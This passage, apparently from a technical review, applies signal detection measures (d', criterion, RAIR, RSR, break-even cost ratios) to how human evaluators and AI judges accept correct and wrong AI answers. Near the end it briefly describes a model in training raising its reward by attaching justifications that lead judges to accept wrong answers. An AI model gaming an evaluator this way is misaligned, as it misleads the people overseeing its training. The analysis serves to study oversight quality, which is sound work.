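| *Bad News*, 2019 (13,564 players) | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
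| *Bad News*, 2020 (96 players) | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 (58 players) | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 (151 players) | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Control group for *Go Viral!* (235 people) | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

In all four experiments, people became stricter after playing the games, while the area under the ROC curve barely changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mainly make people rate all news as less true, and do not make them better at telling true news from fake when the two sets of items are comparable.

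Their conclusion fits some rows better than others. The area rose by a small but significant amount in the 2019 data, but that survey had only two true items and three fake ones, and players saw the same items both times. The area also rose significantly among the *Go Viral!* players, by 0.03, but it rose by 0.02 in the control group too. Some of the small changes might come from the trapezoidal rule, because playing moved the points along the curve.

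Later results are mixed. Four teams repeated one of the *Bad News* studies with more true tweets, and all found that the game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as belief in false ones. In 2023, Iyengar and colleagues found better discrimination after the game in an Indian sample, but they used different headlines before and after, so their result depends on the two sets being equally hard. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, report that discrimination improves when players also practise with feedback. Their team includes two of the researchers behind the 2019 study. Researchers still disagree about whether these games sharpen judgment or spread general scepticism, according to a recent review, *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*.

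*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates discrimination and the overall threshold from a third factor, people's tendency to accept information more readily when it agrees with their own views. Evaluators may treat AI answers in the same way, and a single criterion for all answers would average over the difference between answers that agree with their views and answers that don't.

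### Why replication doesn't correct a wrong measure

Researchers trusted the belief-bias result partly because it kept replicating. Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) warn that, in general, replication can be misleading. If people discriminate equally well in two conditions but give one of the responses more readily in one condition than in the other, percent correct often differs significantly between the conditions, and a researcher may mistake this for a difference in ability. The error comes from the measure itself, so repeating the study reproduces it, and a larger sample makes it look more certain.

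For example, explanations left the invented evaluator's ROC curve unchanged but lowered H − F by 9 points. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers per condition, that drop is about one standard error, and few researchers would report it as an effect. With 1,000 of each, it is about three standard errors, and most would report that explanations reduce discrimination. Ten more studies of that size would mostly produce the same result, but confidence ratings in a single study could show that the evaluator had only become more lenient.

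## Measures that use the evaluator's first judgment

H counts every correct answer the evaluator accepts, including those the evaluator would have reached alone. To identify those cases, many researchers use a two-step design, in which the evaluator first answers the question alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies.

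The best-known measures based on the evaluator's first judgment come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They borrowed the design from research on human advisers, where a "judge" decides alone, hears from an "advisor" and decides again. They see an ethical difference between AI advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that confirms a mistake the person would have made anyway.

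### RAIR and RSR

When a question has two possible answers, the first judgment, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the first judgment and the advice agree, leaving four outcomes. If the person keeps an answer that the AI agrees with, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. If the person abandons that answer, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

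| First judgment | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Switched to correct advice |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer |
| Right | Wrong | Correct | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) uses the first two rows, and relative self-reliance (RSR) uses the last two:

RAIR = switched to correct advice / (switched to correct advice + kept a wrong answer)

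RSR = kept a right answer / (kept a right answer + gave up a right answer)

Both equal 1 for a perfect evaluator. It is safer to take the formulas from the original paper than from later ones. The appendix of *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) labels both formulas RAIR, and Raees and Papangelis print a version of RSR with the same numerator and denominator, which would always equal 1.

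Suppose an evaluator judges 100 questions with correct advice and 100 with wrong advice, and gets 60% of each set right before seeing the advice. The evaluator then disagrees with 40 pieces of correct advice and 60 pieces of wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (of 40) | 16 | 24 |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (of 60) | 42 | 30 |
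| RAIR | 40% | 60% |
| RSR | 70% | 50% |

With only two possible answers, an evaluator who initially disagrees with correct advice must be wrong, and switching means accepting the advice. RAIR is therefore H calculated only on cases of initial disagreement, and by the same reasoning, 1 − RSR is F calculated only on those cases. Explanations that raise acceptance of both correct and wrong advice could thus be reported as having two separate effects, better reliance on the AI and worse self-reliance. In the example, acceptance of correct advice rose from 40% to 60% and acceptance of wrong advice from 30% to 50%, so the gap stayed at 10 points.

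The signal-detection formulas carry over too. Since z(1 − RSR) = −z(RSR),

d' on disagreement cases = z(RAIR) + z(RSR)

c on disagreement cases = [z(RSR) − z(RAIR)]/2

Here d' barely moves, from 0.27 to 0.25, while c falls from +0.39 to −0.13. The explanations produced blanket acceptance.

A quick check for discrimination is whether RAIR and RSR add up to more than 100%. They add up to exactly 100% for an evaluator who always takes the advice (100% and 0%), never takes it (0% and 100%) or tosses a coin (50% and 50%). The sum is 110% in both columns of the example.

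*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports results that need this check. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations based on features of the case (99% interval), and lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% interval). Blanket acceptance would raise RAIR and lower RSR, though the two changes can't simply be added because the comparison groups differ. The same paper reports that high-ability participants had both a higher RAIR and a higher RSR on complex cases than on simple ones, and accepting the AI's answers more readily can't raise both measures.

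The diagnosis experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows why RSR is misleading on its own. RSR was higher for the dengue-heavy tool than for the balanced one (75% against 58%), which suggests better resistance to errors. But RAIR was only 12% for the dengue-heavy tool, so its RSR and RAIR add up to 87%, against 113% for the balanced one. People changed their diagnosis more often when the dengue-heavy tool was wrong (25%) than when it was right (12%).

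That comparison is only approximate because there were three possible diagnoses. Someone who abandons a correct diagnosis may choose a third one that the tool didn't suggest, which lowers RSR even though the person rejected the advice. And if the person and the tool make different mistakes, the case counts towards neither measure, even though they disagree. Ten of the studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis involve decisions with more than two options.

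Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 200 people. *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises their results as showing that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. The used-car experiment found the same pattern, which doesn't establish better discrimination in either study.

### What the first judgment costs

RSR ignores errors that the evaluator and the AI share. If evaluators always keep an answer that the AI confirms, the overall rates are

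H = r + (1 − r) × RAIR

F = (1 − s) + s × (1 − RSR)

where r is the share of first judgments that are right when the advice is correct, and s is the share that are right when it is wrong. In the invented example without explanations, H is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76% and F is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%. The evaluator had already made 40 of those 58 mistakes before seeing the advice, and RSR covers only the other 18.

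Excluding shared errors makes sense for studying how advice changes minds, but it can hide the benefit of an explanation. Suppose a radiologist overlooks a small bleed and the AI misses it too, but its explanation lists the regions it examined and leaves out the one with the bleed. If the radiologist looks there and finds it, the explanation has prevented a serious mistake, yet neither RAIR nor RSR changes. Raees and Papangelis describe a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that keeps all eight combinations, but only two of the 22 studies use it.

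The two measures also use different questions, since RAIR covers those the evaluator first got wrong and RSR those the evaluator first got right. People are often surer of their right answers than their wrong ones, so they may be more likely to keep the right ones even without reading the explanation. Their RAIR and RSR would then add up to more than 100% because they can tell when their own answers are likely to be right. Comparing conditions with and without explanations removes this effect only if first judgments are equally good in both.

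Von Felten and colleagues found that using a tool changed people's first judgments over time, and explanations could do the same. If explanations teach people something about the task, people will get more first judgments right, which will leave mainly the harder questions in RAIR's denominator. RAIR could then fall because the explanations helped.

Leaving out the agreement cases also makes the samples smaller. In the used-car experiment, each person saw 12 pieces of correct advice and 4 pieces of wrong advice. If people judged 60% of the listings correctly alone, a two-step version would base each person's RAIR on about five cases and RSR on two or three. About one person in 40 would have no RSR at all, because they got all four wrong-advice listings wrong at first. If experts judged 95% correctly alone, more than half of them would have no RAIR, because they got all 12 correct-advice listings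 right at first. People and AI systems often find the same questions hard, which leaves even fewer cases for RSR. Pooling cases across people avoids undefined values, but gives more weight to those who disagree with the AI more often.

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor their final decision on their first one, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR, as a stricter criterion would. Overconfidence could have a similar effect. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found that among 249 people answering logic questions with AI advice, those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less.

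He and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on three techniques that make people think before accepting advice: asking for a first answer, showing advice only on request, and making people wait for it. These techniques reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. A two-step study also asks for a first answer, so it applies a treatment against over-reliance in every condition, including the one without explanations. It could therefore miss blanket acceptance that the same explanations would cause when people see the advice immediately.

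Some evaluators can't give a first judgment because they can't produce an answer themselves, though they may be able to check one, such as a long program or a mathematical proof. If a researcher counts "I don't know" as a wrong first answer, every correct program enters RAIR's denominator and RAIR becomes identical to H. RSR is undefined because the reviewer never had a right answer to keep. A researcher could instead ask for a verdict on the program before and after showing the explanation. This shows what the explanation changed, provided the researcher counts changes in both directions for correct and wrong programs. The flip rate covers only one of these four kinds of change.

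### Separating the amount of reliance from its quality

Schoeffer and colleagues avoid these problems by using designs that show the advice from the start. They sort trials by whether the person accepted the advice and whether it was correct, and distinguish the quantity of reliance from its quality. Quantity is the acceptance rate, which is the agreement rate from the first section. Quality depends on which pieces of advice the person accepts.

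For a task with two possible answers, the range of accuracy at a given acceptance rate follows from simple counting. Let a be the acceptance rate, p the share of advice that is correct, and x the share of all trials in which the person accepts correct advice. The person then accepts wrong advice on a − x of the trials, and rejects wrong advice on the remaining (1 − p) − (a − x). Adding up the right decisions gives

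accuracy = x + (1 − p) − (a − x) = 2x + 1 − p − a

With a and p fixed, accuracy depends only on x. It is highest when the person accepts as much correct advice as possible, so x is the smaller of a and p. It is lowest when the person accepts the wrong advice first, so x is 0 or, if the person accepts more advice than there is wrong advice, a − (1 − p). A person who picks at random accepts correct advice on a × p of the trials. Substituting these values gives

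best accuracy = 1 − |a − p|

worst accuracy = |a + p − 1|

chance accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

When an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, the formulas give the same range as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. For people who follow it 90% of the time, the paper prints a range of 43.3% to 77.7%, but the correct range is 56.7% to 76.7%. Suppose the AI makes 30 recommendations, 20 of them correct, and a person rejects three. If all three are wrong, the person makes 23 right decisions, or 76.7%. If all three are correct, the person makes 17, or 56.7%. The printed lower limit equals 100% minus the correct one, which suggests a subtraction error.

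The same paper compares people's accuracy with the midpoint of the range. In its pilot study of loan decisions, 121 people were right 66.1% of the time on average, close to the midpoint of 66.7%. But the midpoint is different from the accuracy people would get by accepting the same share of advice at random. When the AI is right more than half the time and people accept its advice more often than it is correct, the midpoint equals the AI's accuracy, p. These participants accepted about 76% of the advice. Accepting that share at random would have made them right 58.7% of the time, so they did about 7 points better than chance.

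### How much of the used-car gain came from accepting more

Mishra and colleagues showed the advice from the start in the used-car experiment, so there is no first judgment from which to compute RAIR or RSR. The counts are still enough to compute the split into quantity and quality.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Worst possible accuracy | 42.4% | 46.5% |
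| Chance accuracy | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Observed accuracy | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| Best possible accuracy | 92.4% | 96.5% |

Accuracy rose by 2.9 points before rounding. Of that gain, 2.0 points came from a rise in chance accuracy, which is what people would have gained by accepting more advice at random. The other 0.9 points came from accepting advice more selectively, which raised people's margin over chance from 3.7 to 4.6 points.

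The distance above chance is a rescaled version of the gap H − F:

accuracy − chance accuracy = 2p(1 − p) × (H − F)

At p = 0.75 the multiplier is 0.375. The split therefore adds no information to H, F and p, but it expresses discrimination in points of accuracy. It can also be used for the experiment's other comparisons.

| Addition to the display | From accepting more | From accepting more selectively | Total change in accuracy |
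|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Separate verdicts | +2.6 | −0.4 | +2.2 |
| Both, compared with neither | +4.6 | +0.5 | +5.1 |

With the separate verdicts, people accepted more advice, which would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points if the extra acceptances had been random. The actual gain was smaller because people became slightly worse at choosing which advice to accept. Almost all of the gain from the fullest display came from people accepting advice more readily.

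The interval for the change in H − F with explanations was ±7.0 points, or ±2.6 points of accuracy, so the 0.9 points due to selectivity could be anything from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 3.5. The 2.0 points due to accepting more have an interval of about ±1.5, before allowing for differences between people.

Like H − F, the split assumes that the ROC curve is a straight line. The acceptance rate changed by only about 4 points with explanations, so the assumption matters little in that study, but a study with a large shift should also report d'.

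The split also applies to the loan pilot, in which the explanation was the predicted financial outcome of lending and of not lending. People who saw it were 65.5% accurate, compared with 65.9% for people who saw only the recommendation. They accepted more recommendations, about 80% against 74%, which alone would have raised their accuracy by about 2 points. But they were less selective about which ones they accepted, which lowered it by about 2 points, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The sample was small, and neither the difference in accuracy nor the rise in acceptance of wrong advice was statistically significant.

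The formulas also show when a person and an AI together could do better than the AI alone, which Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity. The best possible accuracy exceeds the AI's own accuracy, p, only if the acceptance rate is above 2p − 1 and below 1. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, a person must accept more than half of the advice, and for one that is right 90% of the time, more than 80%. The used-car participants accepted 71.5% of the advice with explanations, so in principle they could have beaten the AI's 75%. They fell about 10 points short because they rejected too many correct recommendations and too few wrong ones.

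### What studies report

Raees and Papangelis counted how many of their 22 studies use each measure.

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first judgment and the advice disagree | 5 |

The last measure, used by He and colleagues, is pooled accuracy on disagreement cases only, and it has the same weakness. In the invented example with 100 pieces of correct and 100 of wrong advice, explanations lower it from 58% to 54%. If 90% of the advice were correct and the evaluator's RAIR, RSR and skill at answering alone stayed the same, explanations would raise it from 44% to 59%.

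The denominator of "over-reliance" varies, so comparing it across papers requires checking the definitions first. The term often means F, the share of all wrong advice that people accept, which is 58% in the example without explanations. Restricting it to disagreement cases gives 1 − RSR, or 30%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print gives 18%, because it divides the right answers people gave up by all disagreement cases, including those where the advice was correct.

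Of the 22 studies the review lists, 16 report at least one complete pair of measures, either over-reliance with under-reliance or RAIR with RSR. Five report over-reliance without under-reliance, and one reports RAIR without RSR. The share that report a complete pair is probably lower in the wider literature, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

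## Deciding whether more acceptance is good or bad

Whether a lower criterion helps or hurts depends on how many of the answers are correct and how harmful each kind of error is.

### The best criterion

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs C_A and rejecting a correct one costs C_R. An evaluator who has formed an impression x of an answer should accept it when the expected cost of rejecting is higher than the expected cost of accepting:

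P(correct given x) × C_R > P(wrong given x) × C_A

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is correct equal p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio L(x), which measures how much more often correct answers produce that impression than wrong ones do. The evaluator should therefore accept when L(x) exceeds

β* = (1 − p)/p × C_A/C_R

This is the odds of a wrong answer times the ratio of the two costs. In the standard model, with two bell curves of equal width a distance d' apart, L(x) = exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β* gives the best threshold, k = ln(β*)/d' + d'/2. The criterion is measured from the midpoint, d'/2, so

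c* = ln(β*)/d'

*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of a drug's effect on monkeys' decisions, uses the same formula and credits β* to Tanner and Swets. It defines each cost as the difference in value between two outcomes. By that definition, the cost of a false acceptance is the value of rejecting the wrong answer minus the value of accepting it, which includes any benefit the evaluator loses by missing the error.

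Because c* has d' in the denominator, an evaluator with weak discrimination should use an extreme criterion. Such an evaluator's impressions are poor evidence of whether an answer is right, so the evaluator should usually accept or reject answers according to the base rate and how bad each kind of error is.

### How accuracy rewards accepting everything

In the used-car experiment, 75% of the advice was correct, and people who saw explanations had a d' of about 0.35. If both errors are equally bad, β* is 1/3 and the best criterion is ln(1/3)/0.35 = −3.1. At that criterion, people would accept more than 99.9% of the correct advice and 99.8% of the wrong advice. They would be right 75% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they accepted everything. They were actually right 65.4% of the time.

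Training or paying these evaluators for accuracy therefore encourages them to stop evaluating. Their observed criterion was −0.49, which would be optimal if a false acceptance were about 2.5 times as bad as a false rejection, or if the two errors were equally bad and only 54% of the advice were correct. We can't tell from the verdicts whether people were cautious, underestimated the AI or had no consistent policy.

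The next table shows the best policy at p = 0.75 for different costs, with a much more discerning evaluator for comparison.

| Cost of a false acceptance, relative to a false rejection | Best c at d' = 0.35 | Correct and wrong answers accepted | Best c at d' = 2 | Correct and wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1 | over 99.9%, 99.8% | −0.55 | 94%, 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 57%, 43% | 0 | 84%, 16% |
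| 5 | +1.5 | 10%, 5% | +0.26 | 77%, 10% |
| 10 | +3.4 | under 0.1%, under 0.1% | +0.60 | 66%, 5% |

The weaker evaluator does best by accepting nearly everything when accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, and by rejecting nearly everything when it is ten times as bad. The better evaluator should become only moderately stricter over that range, and should still accept most correct answers even when accepting a wrong one is ten times as bad. Better discrimination is valuable partly because it makes the choice of criterion matter less.

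The formula requires a known base rate, which can differ between groups of answers. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) notes that people can do better by using different criteria for different outputs from a decision aid. If an AI is right 95% of the time when it reports high confidence and 60% of the time otherwise, an evaluator should accept the high-confidence answers more readily. In the used-car experiment, people had no such reason to lower the criterion when the photograph and specification verdicts matched.

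### Finding the cost ratio at which an explanation stops paying

To decide whether an explanation was worth having, we need some view of how much harm each kind of error does. The table gives the expected harm for 100 pieces of used-car advice, 75 correct and 25 wrong, with each false rejection counted as 1 unit.

| Policy | Equal costs | False acceptance costs 5 | False acceptance costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
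| Accept everything | 25 | 125 | 250 |
| Reject everything | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| People without explanations | 38 | 98 | 173 |
| People with explanations | 35 | 97 | 175 |
| Best criterion at d' = 0.35 | 25 | 74 | 75 |

Explanations lower the cost at ratios of 1 and 5 and raise it at 10. They led people to accept 67 more pieces of correct advice and 11 more pieces of wrong advice, so the break-even ratio is 67/11, or about 6. In general, when H and F both rise,

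break-even cost ratio = p × ΔH / [(1 − p) × ΔF]

Showing separate verdicts for the photograph and the specification raised pooled accuracy, but the break-even ratio is only about 2.4, so this display did more harm than good if missing an error is three times as bad as rejecting correct advice.

The break-even ratio of 6 for explanations is very uncertain because the change in F is uncertain. If F really rose by 8.5 points, the top of its 95% interval, and H rose by the amount observed, the break-even ratio would be about 1.6. If F fell, explanations would be worthwhile at any ratio.

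Even where explanations helped, the evaluators may not have been worth consulting. If a false acceptance costs 5 times as much as a false rejection, rejecting every answer has a total cost of 75, compared with 97 for people with explanations. Their verdicts beat both accepting everything and rejecting everything only when this cost ratio is between 2.0 and 3.6. Without explanations, the range was 2.3 to 3.5. An evaluator's range runs from p(1 − H)/[(1 − p)(1 − F)] to pH/[(1 − p)F], where p is the proportion of answers that are right, H is the proportion of right answers accepted, and F is the proportion of wrong answers accepted. The range widens as the evaluator gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

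These costs suit an organisation that discards or redoes rejected answers. In the used-car task, rejecting "reasonable" meant choosing "overpriced". A buyer would care more about whether a mistake led to a bad purchase or a missed bargain than about whether the AI had made the same mistake.

When people disagree about how bad each kind of error is, a researcher can report the ratio of harms at which the preferred option changes and let readers apply their own values. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) does this when comparing judges' pretrial decisions with those of a risk-scoring algorithm alone. For failure to appear in court, the judges' decisions were preferable if a false positive (flagging someone as a risk who would have appeared) was at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate that detailed reasoning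 traces, which made AI overseers stricter, break even only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

With confidence ratings, a researcher can find the best cut-off without assuming bell curves, by adding up the weighted errors at each step of the scale. The hypothetical evaluator from the section on ROC curves judged 100 correct and 100 wrong answers without explanations. If both kinds of error count as 1, the totals are 68 at the strict cut-off, 66 at the middle one and 80 at the lenient one, so the middle cut-off, which is the ordinary line between accepting and rejecting, is best. If a false acceptance counts as 2 instead, the totals are 80, 100 and 149, and the evaluator should accept only answers rated "definitely correct".

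Telling evaluators the base rate may not lead them to use the best cut-off for accepting answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) gave language models different base rates for texts they had to judge. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. Models that had only gone through initial training shifted by 6–51% of that amount. After further training, five of the six shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as they should have. A developer using an AI judge can instead collect its ratings and choose the cut-off from a test set with known answers.

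### When people accept too little

The used-car participants could have raised their accuracy by accepting the AI's advice more often, and the same pattern appears in a much larger body of data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

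In the terms of the previous section, RAIR is 34% and RSR is 80%, which gives a d' of 0.43 and a criterion of +0.63 on disagreement cases. But the AI was right in about 62% of those cases, so the best criterion is −1.1 if both kinds of error are equally bad. Moving the criterion there would have raised accuracy on disagreements from about 52% to 63% without improving discrimination. These figures are only approximate because they are calculated from averages over very different tasks. Still, an explanation that led people to accept every AI answer would probably have raised accuracy in many of these settings.

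Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This tiebreak procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average. The tiebreaker agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d' of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of people who saw the advice. The criterion differed more, at −0.31 for the tiebreaker and +0.63 for people who saw the advice. Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of AI advice both to people's poor ability to tell right advice from wrong and to their using too little of it. On these averages, the tiebreaker's advantage comes mostly from agreeing with the AI more often.

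The procedure has two drawbacks. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set, and it let through more of the AI's errors. Those extra errors would matter more if wrongly accepting an answer were worse than wrongly rejecting one.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

The best criterion takes an evaluator's discrimination as given. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues instead ask how well a rational decision-maker could do with the same information. They assume the person first reaches an answer alone and then, if the AI disagrees, chooses between the two answers. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer.

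They compare people's actual performance with three values, each measured as an expected payoff:

- The rational baseline is the better result of always using the person's first answer or always using the AI's.
- The rational benchmark is the result of a decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how they relate to the truth, and makes the best choice each time.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best result for that same decision-maker when forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did.

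Combining the person and the AI could add at most the difference between the baseline and the rational benchmark. Reliance loss is the drop from the rational benchmark to the mis-reliant benchmark, and discrimination loss is the drop from the mis-reliant benchmark to actual performance, each divided by that difference.

The averages from Berger and colleagues can serve as an example. The person and the AI were both right in about 56% of cases and both wrong in 10%. Only the AI was right in 21%, and only the person in 13%. Suppose every correct decision is worth one point, people keep any answer the AI confirms, and the rational decision-maker can always tell who is right.

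| Quantity | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 56 + 13 | 69% |
| AI alone (rational baseline) | 56 + 21 | 77% |
| Rational benchmark | 56 + 21 + 13 | 90% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 56 + 9.7 + 13 | 78.7% |
| People with AI advice | 56 + 7.1 + 10.4 | 73.5% |

People followed the AI in 9.7% of all cases, or 29% of the disagreements. Someone who chose perfectly but could follow the AI only that often would pick only disagreements where the AI was right, and would still miss most of those. Reliance loss is (90 − 78.7)/13 = 0.87, and discrimination loss is (78.7 − 73.5)/13 = 0.40. They add up to more than 1 because people did worse than the AI alone.

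Guo and colleagues got the opposite result when they reanalyzed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People answered multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI gave explanations in three conditions and none in a fourth. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people in all four conditions followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would. But the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational one, so following the AI too often reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and warning people to trust the AI less would have helped them little.

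Another reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Always following the AI would have been more accurate than the people were in every condition. Half the reviews were fake, and people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, according to Berger and colleagues, which is barely better than guessing. They could add almost nothing to the AI's judgments, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

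The rational benchmark can be unrealistically high. Guo and colleagues' main calculation gives an upper bound because, like the example above, it treats each case as unique and its right answer as knowable. They also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and choosing the best policy for each group, and their main conclusions hold with that bound too.

The "appropriate" reliance level assumes an evaluator who reads the evidence perfectly. In the worked example it is 62%, the share of disagreements in which the AI was right. But for people with a d' of 0.43, the best criterion would have them follow the AI in about 87% of disagreements. An evaluator who cannot tell good advice from bad should rely on a mostly accurate AI more than the framework's rational decision-maker does.

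### When acceptance earns a reward

A policy that is best for accuracy can be useless for training. When accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, correct answers earn H on average and wrong ones F. Subtracting the overall average, which is the agreement rate q, gives the advantage that training acts on:

expected advantage of a correct answer = H − q = (1 − p)(H − F)

expected advantage of a wrong answer = F − q = −p(H − F)

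The gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers is H − F. In the used-car example, the criterion that maximises accuracy makes this gap about 0.001, because nearly every answer gets the same reward. Under the standard model, the gap is largest at c = 0, whatever the base rate, where it would be 0.14 for the same people. A developer collecting verdicts for training may therefore want stricter evaluators than one who only wants correct decisions.

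Developers also use accepted answers as examples for a model to imitate. They then need to know how many of those answers are wrong:

share of rewarded answers that are wrong = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The table shows the results of both formulas for the used-car experiment and for the AI judges that Cai and colleagues tested. The results for the AI judges use their average rates with and without plain justifications.

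| | p | Reward gap (H − F) | Average reward | Rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, without explanations | 0.75 | 0.099 | 0.67 | 22.2% |
| Used cars, with explanations | 0.75 | 0.123 | 0.72 | 21.8% |
| AI judges, without explanations | 0.47 | 0.191 | 0.67 | 46% |
| AI judges, with plain justifications | 0.47 | 0.171 | 0.78 | 48% |

The used-car explanations slightly improved both measures, though the change in the gap has an interval of about ±0.07. For the AI judges, average reward rose by 12 points, but the gap shrank and a larger share of the accepted answers were wrong. That share also depends heavily on the base rate of correct answers. If only one answer in ten were correct, 88% of the answers accepted by people with explanations would be wrong.

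The effect on learning also depends on the training method. Some methods divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which falls when an evaluator accepts nearly everything. With that division, the AI judges' gap is about 2% larger with justifications, rather than 10% smaller. Gupta and Joshi point out that scaling by H − F is exact only for methods that subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

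A lenient evaluator doesn't necessarily spoil training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a set of tests that accepted too many wrong computer programs but still favoured correct ones. Training reward was 8.37 points too high, yet training did not make wrong answers more common. However, H − F does not fully determine how well training works. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues with H − F at 0.3, final accuracy was 14.6% when most of the checker's errors were false acceptances and 16.0% when most were false rejections.

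The formulas also assume that every answer comes with the same style of explanation. A model in training may explain only some of its answers, and it can then increase its reward by adding explanations as well as by being right. Adding a justification raised the AI judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 13 points on average, while the gap in acceptance between correct and wrong answers was 17 to 19 points. Seven of the 14 judges, all open-source models, were more likely to accept a wrong answer with a plain justification than a correct answer without one. Training against such a judge would at first favour justified answers, including wrong ones, over correct answers without a justification. Once every answer had a justification, correct answers would again receive more reward on average.

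## What studies of human evaluators found

Explanations have often made people accept more of an AI's answers, and in several studies people accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. In one experiment with logic questions, though, people who read explanations followed more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Many studies don't report enough to tell which of these happened.

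### When people accept more of everything

In an influential early paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

The study that used the law school questions mentioned in the previous section also used beer and book reviews, and Berger and colleagues describe that part of the design. People read 50 reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative, with help from a text classifier that was right 84% of the time. One group saw the classifier's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words that had influenced the classifier, or phrases that a human expert had picked out. Each group had roughly 90 to 100 people, who learned after every review whether they had been right.

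When an AI is this accurate, pooled accuracy can hold steady even if F rises a lot. The break-even ratio is 84/16, or 5.25, so an explanation that raised H by 2 points could raise F by 10 without lowering accuracy. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews, so any estimate of F depends on how convincing those eight wrong answers were.

The effect of an explanation can also depend on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. The advice was right for 11 of the 15. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw which facts about the student had counted for and against the AI's prediction, shown as highlighting, a bar chart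 or text.

The table covers only cases where a person's first choice differed from the advice, so its first two columns are RAIR and 1 − RSR. The values of d' and c follow from them.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% | 0.36 | +0.23 |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 | +0.15 |
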